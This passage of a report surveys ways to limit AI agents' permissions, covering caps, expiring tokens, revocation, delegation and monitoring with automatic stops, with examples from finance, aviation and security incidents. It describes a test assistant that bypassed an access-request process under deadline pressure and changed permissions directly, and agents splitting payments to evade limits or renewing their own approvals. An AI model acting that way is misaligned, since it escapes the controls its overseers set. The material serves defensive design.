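The smallest set of permissions isn't always unique. Suppose the agent can look up a supplier's address with access either to all contracts or to all mail. Neither permission includes the other, so the choice depends entirely on the penalty someone assigned to each. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) notes that Zhu and colleagues do not discuss whether their optimum is unique. Zhou and Zhang met the same problem when comparing an agent's plans. A company that uses such a system should probably set the penalties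 itself, since they reflect a judgement about which of its data is most sensitive.

### The rules users write for themselves

Individual users often write much broader rules than these, like the Claude Code rules that cover every Python command. Broad rules are tempting because a user who writes a narrow rule for one test script still gets prompts for every other script. A broad rule also stays in force after the job it was written for, unless the user removes it.

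In June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had an allow-rule for shell commands, and that share was growing by roughly five percentage points every five weeks. Anthropic adds that 5% allow any shell command outright and another 43% have rules, like the Python one, that are essentially equivalent. It doesn't make clear whether these are percentages of all active users or only of those who wrote a rule, so the share of active users with a practically unlimited rule is either 48% or about 24%.

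Auto mode ignores these rules, but they apply again when the user switches to another mode. Organisations can also add their own hard blocks.

### Yan's comparison of three designs

Developers write these rules to get rid of prompts, and they understand technical terms such as "shell command". Yan studied people without a professional software background, who would need rules in plainer language. In August 2026, 113 of them supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, an airport trip and tidying up afterwards. The assistant took 18 actions, of which the user's goals required 11. The other seven were overreach, such as reading bank transactions, posting publicly that the user was travelling or buying a $25 lounge pass.

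Yan compared three designs. The first group of participants approved or denied every action. For the second group, a model let some actions run and sent the rest, including all seven cases of overreach, to the participant. The third group wrote standing rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information.

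| | Approved every action | Model reviewed first | Wrote rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Overreach prompts approved | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Time spent, including writing rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

After statistical adjustment, people who wrote rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than those who approved every action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). They also blocked 14.5 points less than the group with a reviewing model, but that difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Writing rules reduced the number of prompts but did not reliably save time over such a short day. All three groups reported a strong sense of control.

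The rules explain much of this. Of the 140 that participants wrote, 114 were "ask" rules, 16 were "never" and 10 were "allow". The group faced 245 cases of overreach. "Never" rules blocked 31 of these and "allow" rules let 15 run. The remaining 199 triggered approval prompts, and participants approved 133 of them, about 90% of the overreach that went ahead.

It isn't clear why participants in the rules group approved so much more than the other groups. Those who had written "never" didn't get prompts for those actions, so the prompts went to a more permissive set of people. This explains at most part of the gap, because 60% of all overreach in the rules group went ahead, even counting what the "never" rules blocked. Perhaps people who had just written a rule felt they had already dealt with the risk, but Yan's data can't show whether this is right.

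The simulated day was short and involved no real money or messages. Yan also added participants to the rules group after the first random assignment, which could have biased the comparison. The original sample showed a similar gap of 25.0 points, but only 16 people in it wrote rules.

### Why fixed limits come out better

The study is evidence against letting users write broad rules and choose "ask" for all of them. It provides little evidence against limits that settle the decision in advance, because 114 of the 140 rules left the decision to an approval prompt, and people are weak reviewers of such prompts.

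Both actions in the private information category were overreach, so a rule of "never" would have blocked no useful work. Yet 23 of the 35 participants chose "ask", and two chose "allow". If all 35 had chosen "never", another 36 cases of overreach would have been blocked, and the group's blocking rate would have risen from 39.6% to 54.3%. The participants could not have known this when they wrote their rules.

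In the other three categories, six "never" rules blocked 11 cases of overreach, but they also blocked 11 actions that the user's goals required. A category like "spending money" includes both the airport ride the user wanted and the lounge pass nobody requested. Yan suggests narrower rules based on the recipient, amount, purpose or type of data. The system could also learn from repeated approvals and offer, for example, to allow messages to one person.

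Plain-language categories are also harder to enforce reliably than numeric limits. Code can compare an amount with $5,000 exactly, but software has to judge which tools "delete something", a step the experiment avoided by sorting the actions in advance. Yan built a proxy that uses a language model to make this judgment. In a simulation, a "never" rule failed to stop 14% of the tools that belonged in the blocked category, and Yan concludes that the method isn't reliable enough to be a security boundary by itself.

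### A cap of $100,000 per 15 minutes

The invoice agent normally pays out $2 million in eight hours, or about $62,500 every 15 minutes. The company could cap payments at $100,000 in any 15-minute period, counted across all copies of the agent. If a payment would take the total past the cap, the enforcement point blocks it and suspends the agent.

Let C be the cap, s the amount that the agent has already paid in the past 15 minutes, and r the rate at which a fault spends money. The cap then stops the fault after

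T = (C − s) / r

The runaway fault spends $10,000 a second. If it starts when the agent has paid nothing recently, the cap stops it after ten seconds, and the company loses $100,000. In the middle of a normal day, the agent's recent payments, s, total about $62,500, so the cap stops the fault in less than four seconds and the company loses $37,500.

The cap keeps the loss this low only if the company meets three conditions. The 15-minute period should move forward continuously, because a counter that resets every 15 minutes would let a faulty agent spend $100,000 just before the reset and another $100,000 just after it. The counter should also include each payment when the agent requests it, because the agent could send ten payments a second before the bank confirms the first. Finally, the agent must stay suspended until a person has found the cause. If it resumed whenever the total fell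 below the cap, the fault could cost $400,000 an hour, about four times as much as with the slow clerk who approves each payment.

A tighter cap would stop faults sooner but also interrupt more legitimate work. If payments double at the end of the month, the normal total rises to $125,000 per 15 minutes, and the agent will stop every time it reaches the $100,000 cap. Finance can raise the cap for those days in advance. If it waits until the agent has stopped and suppliers are complaining, whoever raises the cap will be under the same pressure as a reviewer with a long queue.

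### Harm within the limits

A slower fault could stay under this cap indefinitely. Normal traffic is $37,500 below the cap in each 15-minute period, so a fault could add 37 wrong payments of $1,000 per period without triggering it. Over an eight-hour day, the loss would be almost $1.2 million. A second cap of $2.2 million a day would reduce that loss to about $200,000. Additional caps help, but each must be set somewhat above normal traffic, so a fault can still cause losses within that margin.

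The agent's ordinary error, one wrong $1,000 payment a day, is within every limit described so far. No cap could block it and still let the other 1,999 payments through. A low price also doesn't show that the user wanted a purchase. In Yan's simulated day, a $20 spending limit would have blocked the lounge pass but allowed $12 of travel insurance, which was also overreach.

An agent can also split a harmful action into parts that are each acceptable. If payments over $5,000 go to a clerk, an agent can avoid this by paying $9,000 as two payments of $4,500. It may do so without intending to evade the limit, because an agent that receives a refusal may look for another way to finish the job. The two Progent rules for the invoice agent would not catch this, because they check each call's arguments separately. The company would need a separate counter for the total paid to each account.

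Permissions can combine across agents too. For example, one agent is allowed to update the supplier register and another is allowed to pay any account in it. If a fraudulent email leads the first agent to change a supplier's account number, the second then pays the thief. Neither agent has exceeded its permissions, and a check on the payment would show a registered account and a normal amount.

*A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) proposes analysing permissions across the whole organisation to find such combinations before the agents start work. The company could then require a person to confirm changes to account numbers, or block payments to a changed account for ten days while someone phones the supplier. That would close this particular route, but an analysis of permissions can't show whether a supplier's $900 invoice is inflated.

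## Permissions that expire

The $5,000 limit on single payments and the $100,000 cap restrict how much the invoice agent can pay, but not how long it can keep paying. If the company gives the agent a banking token in January and moves the work to other software in June, the token may still work in December, and anyone who has copied it could make payments within the same limits. A time-limited permission ends unless somebody renews it, so the access stops if people forget about it.

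### Just-in-time access for one batch

Under just-in-time access, the agent has no right to pay between tasks. For a batch of approved invoices, the process could run like this.

1. Request: the agent asks an access service for the right to pay the invoices in batch 212.
2. Check: the service confirms that finance has approved the batch and assigned it to this agent. It sends anything unusual to a clerk.
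3. Credential: the service issues a token that covers payments from one company account to the suppliers in the batch, for 15 minutes.
4. Use: the bank checks the token's signature, scope and expiry time before each payment.
5. Expiry: after 15 minutes the bank refuses the token. If invoices remain, the agent has to ask again, and the service repeats the check.
6. Log: the service records the request, the rule or person that approved it, and what the agent did with the token. The agent cannot edit this record.

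The access service still needs a standing power to issue bank tokens. Just-in-time access puts that power out of the agent's reach but doesn't remove it, and a thief who takes over the service gets more access than any single agent had.

Tomašev and colleagues would reserve expiring permissions for high-stakes work, with a person or an outside party approving the request where appropriate. They would let agents keep standing permissions for routine, easily reversed tasks, because repeated requests slow the work down for little benefit.

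A permission can be even narrower and cover a single use. In Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn’t give an AI agent unlimited authority*, the product manager Vivek Vuppala gives the example of a hypothetical employee, Emily, who asks an assistant for access to a dashboard showing one customer's usage. The assistant is allowed to submit one request for permission to view that dashboard, and this authorization expires if unused.

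Vuppala's design also repeats the check after approval, because the facts behind an approval from Monday may have changed by Wednesday. A separate service grants access only if Emily still works on that customer's account and the approver still has authority over the dashboard. The article describes a design and reports no measurements, but the second check adds little work and would suit payments as well.

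### Emergency access

Sometimes the ordinary check is too slow. The access service may have failed, or the only approver may be asleep while a broken server holds up the payroll. Many hospitals and computing departments therefore keep a "break-glass" route, named after the glass over a fire alarm. The person responding to the problem states a reason and gets broad access without waiting for approval. The system alerts other people immediately, records everything the responder does, and ends the access after a short time, perhaps an hour. Someone else reviews the record, usually within days, and the organization replaces any password that the responder saw.

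The review can show whether someone misused the access and also whether the normal route works. If staff use emergency access every week, the ordinary permissions are probably too narrow or the approvers too slow. But a review cannot reverse a payment, so an emergency right to pay still needs a limit on the amount.

An AI agent should probably not be able to open this route itself. Vuppala's team was testing an assistant that could file access requests when a tester mentioned that the dashboard's owner was away and the deadline was the next day. Within seconds, the assistant skipped the request and tried to change the permission directly. Nobody had told it to do this, and it had treated an ordinary deadline as a reason to bypass the process. A person can instead declare the emergency and give the agent a temporary right to help.

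### How long a permission should last

Computer scientists studied a similar choice in the 1980s. Workstations on a network kept local copies of files from a central server, and had to avoid using a copy after the original had changed. Asking the server before every use was safe but slow. Gray and Cheriton (1989), in *Leases*, proposed that the server give each workstation a lease, which is a right to use its copy without asking for a limited time. During the lease, the server changes the file only with the leaseholder's agreement. If the leaseholder has crashed and can't answer, the server waits until the lease runs out.

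When a workstation reads a file R times a second on average and the lease lasts t seconds, the share of reads that require contact with the server is about

1 / (1 + R × t)

In the system they measured, R was 0.864, so a ten-second lease cut checking traffic to about 10% of what it would be with a check on every read. Longer leases brought little further reduction, since the server's total traffic with ten-second leases was only 4.5% above the level for leases that never end.

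Long leases also had drawbacks. An unreachable leaseholder could delay a change for a long time, and the server had to contact leaseholders that had stopped using the file. Because the server waited, leaseholders did not use outdated copies. Gray and Cheriton contrast their design with the Andrew file system, whose server went ahead with a change when it could not reach a workstation. The workstation could then use an old copy until its next check, up to ten minutes later.

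Permissions usually resemble the Andrew system. If the company decides at noon that the agent should stop paying, a bank that still accepts an unexpired token will keep paying. A shorter term reduces how long an outdated permission stays in force but requires more renewals. The same formula gives the number of renewals for the invoice agent, which makes a payment every 14.4 seconds. The last column shows how much the runaway fault, at $10,000 a second, could cost over a full term.

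| Term of the token | Renewals in a day of 2,000 payments | Payments the fault can make in one term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 387 | 600 | $600,000 |
| 15 minutes | 31 | 9,000 | $9 million |
| 1 hour | 8 | 36,000 | $36 million |
| 8 hours | 1 | 288,000 | $288 million |

In fifteen minutes, the faulty agent makes 9,000 payments, while a clerk who spends 30 seconds on each could make 30, worth $30,000. Fifteen minutes sounds strict because people judge it by human speed.

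The company could try to calculate the best term. Let c be the cost of one renewal, λ the average number of times per second that the company needs to withdraw the right, and h the harm done per second until the right ends. A withdrawal comes on average halfway through a term, so the cost per second is

c / t + λ × h × t / 2

which is lowest at

t = √(2c / (λ × h))

Suppose a renewal costs a tenth of a cent and the company needs to withdraw the right once in a working year of 7.2 million seconds. The best term is just under four minutes for slow misuse, at $1,000 an hour, and 1.2 seconds for the runaway fault. With the 1.2-second term, an agent that makes a payment every 14.4 seconds would need a new token for nearly every payment, which amounts to checking each request.

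A limit on quantity avoids this. The company could issue a token that ends after 15 minutes, 80 payments or $80,000, whichever comes first. The agent normally makes about 63 payments in that time. The fault would use up the token in eight seconds and cost $80,000. This works only if the agent can't get another token straight away, so the access service should refuse a new one until the 15 minutes are over, or ask a clerk. Somebody also has to count the payments, because a bank that checks only a token's signature and expiry time can't tell how often the agent has used it.

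### Cancelling a permission before it expires

A company should be able to grant permissions for longer terms if it can revoke them as soon as it sees a reason. In practice, revocation is difficult because many access tokens are self-contained. The service receiving such a token checks the signature and expiry time itself, without contacting the issuer. This is fast, but it leaves the issuer with no way to revoke the token.

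ERNW's *Token Theft in Microsoft Entra ID (Part 2 of 4)* (2026) gives an example from Microsoft's sign-in service. An administrator who suspects an attack disables an account and revokes its sessions. This cancels the refresh tokens, which are longer-lived credentials that a program exchanges for new access tokens. But an access token that the attacker already has can keep working for up to 90 minutes.

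Shorter token lifetimes would narrow this gap. Microsoft tried them and found that they made its services less pleasant to use and less reliable without removing the risk. Its alternative, continuous access evaluation, notifies the services that accept the tokens of important events.

1. A mail program gets an access token and uses it with the mail service.
2. An administrator revokes the user's sessions. The sign-in service tells the mail service.
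3. The program presents its token again. The token hasn't expired, but the mail service finds the event and refuses it.
4. The program returns to the sign-in service, which checks all its conditions again and asks the user to sign in.

Events that can end a token early include a deleted or disabled account, a changed password and a high risk score. Microsoft therefore allows tokens that can be ended this way to last up to 28 hours, compared with a default of one hour, and says the longer lifetime doesn't weaken security.

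That claim depends on the events arriving and on the service being set up to receive them. Of 740 Microsoft services whose tokens ERNW could read, 33 supported the system, and only seven of those issued the longer-lived tokens. SharePoint and Teams mostly cut off access within 10 to 40 seconds, while Exchange, the mail service, often took up to five minutes, even after a password reset. ERNW made only three measurements for each case, so these times are rough. Microsoft warns of delays of up to 15 minutes.

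The program that requests a token also chooses whether events can cancel it. Someone with a stolen refresh token can therefore request a token that events can't cancel, unless the company has tied refresh tokens to particular devices.

AI agents often run under a software identity instead of a person's account, and continuous access evaluation covers these identities less fully. According to Microsoft's *Continuous access evaluation for workload identities*, it applies to them only when they call Microsoft Graph, the company's general interface to its business services. It does not cover managed identities, a common type whose credentials Microsoft manages. Three events can cancel a token, namely disabling the identity, deleting it or assigning it a high risk score. Office 365 IT Pros' *Revoking Access Tokens for Risky Service Principals* (2026) adds that an administrator can also end an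 application's access by marking it as compromised.

An agent that oversteps its task triggers none of these events until a person or a detection system acts. If the company only narrows the agent's role, the change may not take effect immediately. Microsoft says that changes to group membership can take up to a day to take effect, and ERNW notes that removing a role isn't among the documented events for users, though it did not test what happens.

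In the invoice agent's runaway fault, a revocation that takes 15 minutes to arrive allows the same $9 million loss as a 15-minute token that nobody revokes. Revocation also fails if nobody notices the problem or if the message gets lost, whereas expiry requires only a working clock at the bank. A company that relies on revocation should still limit each permission to the longest term it could tolerate if the revocation never arrived.

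### The Salesloft Drift theft

Drift is an AI chat product that companies put on their websites. In August 2025, its owner, Salesloft, was the starting point for a data theft. Google's threat researchers told The Hacker News (2025) that the theft potentially affected more than 700 organisations. Many customers had connected Drift to Salesforce, where they kept their own customer records, and Drift held tokens for those connections.

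Infosecurity Magazine's *Salesloft* reports the company's explanation of how the thieves got the tokens. Between March and June they had access to Salesloft's account on GitHub, a service for storing code. They then entered Drift's cloud environment and took the tokens. Nothing in this explanation suggests that the chat agent misbehaved. *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how, from 8 August until at least 18 August, the thieves exported large amounts of data and searched it for passwords and keys to other systems.

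Cloudflare (2025), an internet infrastructure company and one of the victims, reconstructed its own case from logs.

- 12 August, 22:14 UTC: the thief logs in to Cloudflare's Salesforce account and lists the kinds of record it contains.
- 13 August: the thief retrieves a first, fairly large set of data about support cases.
- 14 August: the thief spends hours studying how the support system works and how many requests it allows.
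- 16 August: the thief counts the support cases.
- 17 August, 11:11: a bulk job copies the text of the cases in three minutes and 22 seconds. The thief then deletes the job to hide it.
- 20 August: Salesloft revokes the connections.
- 23 August: Salesforce and Salesloft tell Cloudflare.

The revocation came three days after the bulk copy. In a notice on 20 August, Salesloft asked customers to reconnect Drift but gave no sign that anyone had stolen tokens (Krebs on Security, 2025), so customers who read it had little reason to look for a theft.

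Short-lived access tokens alone would not have helped, because the thief also had refresh tokens and could use them to get new ones. An end date on the whole connection might have helped. If someone at Cloudflare had needed to reapprove Drift every day, the thief would probably have lost access before the bulk copy, though perhaps not before the first retrieval, which came 21 hours after the first login. Cloudflare has since begun replacing the secrets for its outside services every week. The bulk copy came about four and a half days after the first login, so a weekly replacement on a random day would have had about a 65% chance of falling between the two. The replacement would have helped only if the thief could no longer reach Drift's systems to take the new token.

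A thief who expects a permission to expire soon can also act faster. The copying took less than four minutes, and no company would reapprove its chat product every four minutes. Stricter limits on what the connection could do, such as a block on bulk exports, would have been a better defence against a quick theft. Cloudflare recommends restricting such connections to known network addresses, which would have stopped the thief's rented servers from using Drift's token.

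Expiry would have been most useful for the secrets in the stolen text. Customers had pasted working keys into support messages, and Cloudflare found 104 of its own API tokens there. It saw no suspicious use of them and replaced them all. If each token had expired an hour after the customer needed help, none would have worked for a thief reading the messages weeks later. Expiry would not have protected the customers' names, contact details or descriptions of their systems, which can't be made private again once stolen.

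### Flying with a listed fault

Aviation uses expiring permissions to let aircraft fly with some equipment broken. Many parts of an airliner have backups, so grounding it for every fault would cancel many safe flights. Each airline therefore keeps a minimum equipment list for each aircraft type it flies, based on a master list for that type and approved by the regulator. The list specifies which items may be out of order, any conditions for flying without them, and how long the airline has to repair them.

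When a crew reports a fault, staff check whether the faulty item is on the list. If it is, mechanics carry out any required procedure, such as disconnecting the part, and put a label in the cockpit. The aircraft can then fly until the deadline. If the item is not on the list and the aircraft needs it, the aircraft stays on the ground.

| Category | Time for repair |
|---|---|
| A | As the entry for that item specifies |
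| B | 3 days |
| C | 10 days |
| D | 120 days |

The day of discovery does not count, so if a crew records a category B fault on 1 June, the permission ends at midnight at the end of 4 June.

Spare parts sometimes arrive late, so the rules allow extensions. In the United States, an airline with the right authorisation can extend a category B or C deadline once, and must tell the FAA within 24 hours. It cannot extend a category A or D deadline on its own authority. European rules also allow extensions for category D, but an extension can be no longer than the original period. The airline can use one only if events outside its control have prevented the repair and it has a plan for making the repair.

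An airline can't use these extensions to keep an aircraft flying indefinitely with the same fault, and the regulator can see if it asks for them often. A company could treat a known weakness in an agent the same way. If the invoice agent's check for duplicate invoices fails, finance might let the agent run for three more days at half the usual payment cap, with one extension if the software supplier is late with the repair. After that the agent stops, even if the supplier promises a repair the next day.

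A short-haul aircraft makes far more flights in three days than a long-haul one, so a period set in days doesn't fully limit exposure. Some category A entries limit the number of flights instead. A fast agent's token should limit the number of payments for much the same reason.

### Payment mandates

In the UK, bank customers can use variable recurring payments to give a licensed payment firm consent with set limits and an end date. The customer approves a mandate once with their bank, and the firm can then start payments of varying size without asking each time. The bank checks every payment against the mandate and refuses any that doesn't fit.

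An invented mandate for one of the invoice agent's suppliers could contain these fields.

| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Account to pay from | The company's current account |
| Account to pay | The supplier's registered account |
| Most per payment | £1,000 |
| Most per period | £4,000 per month |
| Valid from | 1 January 2027 |
| Valid until | 31 March 2027 |
| Purpose type | Payment to a business |

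Because the mandate fixes the payee, the bank refuses to pay a new account even if a fraudulent email persuades the agent that the supplier has moved to it. The company has to approve a new mandate for each supplier, which is a nuisance but gives a clerk a chance to check the account number. The end date is optional in the UK standard, and a mandate without one runs until somebody cancels it, so a company should always set an end date.

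The nine largest UK providers of current accounts have had to support these payments since 2022, but only for transfers between a customer's own accounts. By 2025, these payments made up more than a tenth of the country's open banking payments, which outside firms start from a customer's bank account. Payments to businesses depended on voluntary agreements, and banks and payment firms were still setting up a shared scheme that year.

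In September 2025, Google published the Agent Payments Protocol, which was designed specifically for agents. When the user is present, they sign a cart mandate that names the merchant, the goods and the total price, and the offer has an expiry time. When the agent shops alone, the user signs an intent mandate beforehand. In the first version, this mandate had separate fields for the permitted merchants and products, whether the purchase must be refundable, and the expiry time. The user could state a maximum price in the plain-language description, but a limit written in prose is harder to enforce than a number in its own field. The signatures let a bank or merchant confirm what the user agreed to, but they don't determine who pays for a mistake.

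More than 60 organisations, including Mastercard, American Express and PayPal, backed Google's protocol at its launch. Their support shows interest in the protocol, but not how widely it is used. UK mandates have been used for real payments for longer.

### Ending with the task

A time limit is a poor guide to when an agent has finished its task. If a batch takes four minutes, a 15-minute token leaves 11 minutes in which a thief could use it or the agent could use it by mistake. Tomašev and colleagues want access to last only as long as the immediate task, but then someone has to declare the task over. An agent that has an incentive to keep working, or that has misunderstood its job, may never declare this. An outside event is a more reliable signal. For example, the right to pay invoice 4471 could end when the bank confirms that payment.

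Some tasks never finish, for example because the agent gets stuck waiting for a reply or keeps retrying. A task-based permission therefore also needs a time limit, so that it ends when the task finishes or the time runs out, whichever comes first.

A permission can also end too early, in the middle of the work. Suppose an agent is moving customer records between two databases, deleting each batch from the old one after copying it. If its token expires halfway, half the records are in each database. The access service can reduce this risk by letting the agent start an irreversible step only if the token will last until the step is finished. It can also let the agent keep a narrow right to restore the old state after the main permission ends. Payments already waiting in a queue need a separate rule, since the bank may execute them after the agent has lost the right to make them.

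### Passing rights to sub-agents

An agent may divide its task among other agents. If the invoice agent asks a sub-agent to look up one supplier's address, it could simply share its own token, and the sub-agent would then be able to pay invoices. Tomašev and colleagues say that it should instead pass on only the subset of rights needed for that part of the job. For an agent A that delegates to B, which delegates to C, the rights R and the end times E should satisfy

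R(C) ⊆ R(B) ⊆ R(A) and E(C) ≤ E(B) ≤ E(A)

The address sub-agent might get read access to one record for two minutes. If an attacker takes control of it through injected text, the attacker gets one address.

Some token formats enforce this with mathematics. Google researchers described one, the macaroon, in 2014. The bank starts with a secret key and computes a signature over the token's identifier. Anyone who holds the token can add a restriction, such as "only invoice 4471" or "only until 10:15", and compute a new signature from the old one:

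new signature = HMAC(old signature, restriction)

The HMAC function is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. The holder passes on the new signature and keeps the old one. The sub-agent can add more restrictions but can't remove any, because it would need the earlier signature to do so. The bank knows the original key, so it can repeat the whole calculation and check every restriction. Agents can therefore delegate without contacting the bank.

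Narrower rights for each sub-agent don't limit what the group spends, so the amounts still need a shared count.

Tomašev and colleagues add a separate permission to delegate. An agent that can pay invoices competently may not be able to judge whether another agent can, and in that case they suggest that it consult an outside verifier before passing on any rights. They also want the system to cancel every active token along the chain at once if an agent's reputation score drops suddenly or a detector finds suspicious behaviour. With macaroons, the bank can do this by refusing the original identifier, on which all the later tokens depend. If each agent has a separate token from a different service, somebody has to keep a record of who gave what to whom.

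### Renewal that becomes automatic

An expiry date offers no protection if renewal is certain. Office 365 IT Pros points out that Microsoft Graph sessions normally renew their access tokens automatically, so a user who signs in once keeps access for the whole session without signing in again, even though each token lasts only an hour. Gray and Cheriton noticed the same effect in leases. A workstation that renews its leases early avoids a delay at the next read, but an idle workstation that does this keeps holding leases on files that nobody is using.

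If people approve the renewals, the invoice agent's 31 daily requests would soon look like any other series of identical prompts. A model could answer them instead. Wu and colleagues trained one on 205 people's choices about which personal data an agent may share. It predicted their decisions with 85.1% accuracy, and with 94.4% when it answered only where it was confident. Accuracy was 66.9% when the model had no record of a person's earlier choices.

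At 85.1% accuracy, about one decision in seven is wrong. Even if a permission comes up for renewal every 15 minutes, one that a model wrongly renews may last all day, because the model will probably give the same answer to the same request in the same circumstances. If each decision were independent, the next renewal would have a good chance of correcting the mistake.

A renewal check adds protection only when it uses information that could have changed. The access service could check whether finance has closed the batch, whether the agent has used the permission since the last renewal, and whether the number of refused payments has risen. It could let unused permissions lapse and allow one automatic extension, as with a repair deadline, before a person has to decide. For permission to make large payments, that decision should require something the agent cannot supply. Vuppala suggests a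 passkey (a login credential stored on the person's own device) or a biometric check, because an agent that can click the approval button itself can renew its permission indefinitely.

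## Monitoring with the power to stop

Under a 15-minute token, the invoice agent's runaway fault can cost $9 million, because the bank keeps paying until the token expires. Continuous monitoring is meant to end the fault sooner by having a person or program watch for it and interrupt it while it is happening. Unlike per-request review, monitoring doesn't delay good payments, but some harm always happens before the agent is stopped.

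### What a monitor needs

A monitor for the invoice agent has five parts.

1. A record: the payment gateway logs every payment's time, amount, account and invoice number, and which copy of the agent requested it. The agent can't edit the log.
2. A definition of abnormal: for example, 20 or more payments in a minute across all copies, when about four is normal.
3. A decision-maker: either a program suspends payments by itself, or it alerts a clerk who decides.
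4. A stop: the gateway refuses new payments and the bank cancels those still in its queue. Shutting down one copy of the agent would leave the queue and the other copies running.
5. A known state afterwards: finance can tell which payments left, which the bank cancelled and which are uncertain, so that nobody pays an invoice twice after the restart.

Many organisations build the first three parts and neglect the last two. Knight Capital's staff, for instance, watched the firm's losses grow on a screen they could not use to block orders.

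The loss before a stop is roughly

loss = action rate × (detection delay + stopping time) × harm per action

The detection delay runs from the first harmful action until someone who can stop it finds out. The stopping time runs from then until the harmful actions stop. If an agent makes ten harmful payments of $1,000 each second, and the two periods total 60 seconds, the loss is $600,000.

Suppose the counter takes two of those 60 seconds to raise an alarm, a clerk takes 43 to notice and understand it, and the bank takes 15 to stop paying. If the counter can trigger the stop itself, the clerk's 43 seconds are eliminated and the loss falls to $170,000. If the gateway can also block payments in one second without waiting for the bank, the loss falls to $30,000.

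The formula assumes that every action does about the same harm. This is reasonable for duplicate payments but not for an intruder, who may fail a thousand times before finding a password.

### Five seconds on 6 May 2010

Stock exchanges have used automatic stops for decades. The best-known case is the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when US share prices collapsed within minutes and largely recovered soon afterwards. Staff of the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) reconstructed the afternoon's events in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010).

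At 2:32 p.m. a fund manager started a program to sell about $4 billion of E-Mini contracts, futures on the S&P 500 share index. The program sold at a rate based on recent trading volume, regardless of price. High-speed traders bought the contracts and quickly resold them, largely to one another. This raised the volume, so the program sold faster. By 2:45 it had sold about 35,000 contracts, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*.

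At 2:45:28 the exchange's software paused E-Mini trading for five seconds, as it does when filling the waiting orders would push the price beyond a set range. Traders could enter and cancel orders during the pause, but no orders executed. When trading resumed, prices steadied and then rose.

The timing suggests that the pause helped, but a single event can't prove it, and buyers attracted by low prices might have arrived then anyway. FOW reports that the fund manager's program kept selling into the rising market until 2:51, so the end of its selling doesn't explain the recovery. An advisory committee to the regulators thought the pause had worked well but warned that five seconds might be too short after major news, according to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*.

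The pause covered only the futures. Buyers were also withdrawing from the market in individual shares, where the worst prices came after 2:45. More than 20,000 trades went through at prices over 60% away from those of a few minutes earlier, some at a penny a share.

### Price bands and market-wide halts

The SEC first responded with trading halts for individual shares. Rules it approved in June 2010 required exchanges to stop trading a share for five minutes if its price moved 10% within five minutes, according to CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010). One weakness was that a single mistaken trade could trigger the halt, which came too late to prevent that trade.

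Price bands, which exchanges phased in from 2013, block a trade before it happens if its price is too far from the recent average. For shares in large companies, the band usually extends 5% either side of the average price over the previous five minutes. If that average is $100, no trade can take place below $95 or above $105. When the best available price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in that share pauses for five minutes. The exchange then reopens trading with an auction that sets a single price for the collected orders.

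Market-wide halts stop trading in all US shares. If the S&P 500 falls 7% from the previous day's close, the halt lasts 15 minutes, and a second 15-minute halt follows if the fall reaches 13%. These two halts don't apply in the last 35 minutes of the trading day. If the fall reaches 20%, the market closes until the next day.

The invoice company could combine controls in the same way. It could reject any payment far outside a supplier's usual range, suspend that supplier's account after several rejections, and stop all payments if total spending jumped.

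### More than a thousand halts on 24 August 2015

On 24 August 2015, US markets opened sharply lower after heavy falls in China. SEC staff counted 1,278 trading halts that day in 471 shares and funds. Many were in exchange-traded funds, which hold a basket of investments but trade like a single share.

Traders normally keep a fund's price close to the value of its holdings. When the price falls below that value, they buy the fund and sell the shares it contains. That morning, trading in some of those shares had not started or had been halted, so traders could neither calculate what a fund was worth nor protect themselves by selling its holdings, and many withdrew from the market. The iShares Core S&P 500 fund fell about 26% at one point, while another fund tracking the same index fell less than 8%.

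The halts were one of several causes. Many shares opened late, and some investors had left orders to sell at any price. The halts added to the problem because a fund could reopen at a poor price, get a new price band based on it, and halt again when its price began to recover. Exchanges later changed the reopening auction so that if it produces no price within its limits, the pause continues and the limits widen in steps.

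A company that runs several agents could have a similar problem. If it suspends the agent that updates the supplier register but leaves the payment agent running, payments will go to outdated accounts. Before building a way to stop an agent, the company should list which other agents rely on it.

Traders may also rush to sell before a halt locks them in, and their selling can trigger the halt. Economists call this the magnet effect, and the evidence for it is mixed. China introduced market-wide halts in January 2016, with a 15-minute pause at a 5% fall and closure for the day at 7%. On both 4 and 7 January the market fell 5%, paused, and then reached the 7% limit within minutes of reopening. The regulator dropped the scheme after four trading days. The two thresholds were close together, which gave sellers good reason to hurry, but bad economic news was also driving prices down.

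In a study of daily price limits in Taiwan, Cho, Russell, Tiao and Tsay (2003) found that prices sped up as they approached the upper limit, with only weak evidence of the same "magnet effect" at the lower one. The US market hit its 7% threshold for a trading halt on four days in March 2020, and an industry working group that included the exchanges that operate the halts found no significant magnet effect. The results suggest that the design of a halt matters more than its existence. An AI agent might conceivably act like traders who hurry to sell before a halt if it can see that its remaining allowance is small, so a company has some reason not to show it the running total.

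### Two opposite orders over Überlingen

Aviation has two layers of monitoring against mid-air collisions. Air traffic controllers watch radar and keep aircraft several miles apart, usually acting minutes before a collision could happen. Airliners also carry a collision-avoidance system, TCAS, which exchanges signals with nearby aircraft. If a collision looks possible within about half a minute, the TCAS units on the two aircraft coordinate so that one crew gets an instruction to climb and the other to descend.

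On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev airliner and a DHL cargo Boeing collided near Überlingen in southern Germany. A single controller in Zürich was working two stations while a colleague rested. Maintenance had removed the visual collision warning from his screen and disrupted the telephones. Controllers in Karlsruhe received a warning about two minutes before the collision but could not reach Zürich by phone. They could not intervene themselves because the aircraft were under Zürich's control.

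The Zürich controller noticed the conflict 43 seconds before impact and told the Tupolev to descend. Seven seconds later, TCAS told the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. The Boeing's crew followed TCAS, but the Tupolev's crew followed the controller, who repeated his instruction without knowing what TCAS had ordered. Both aircraft descended and collided, killing all 71 people on board.

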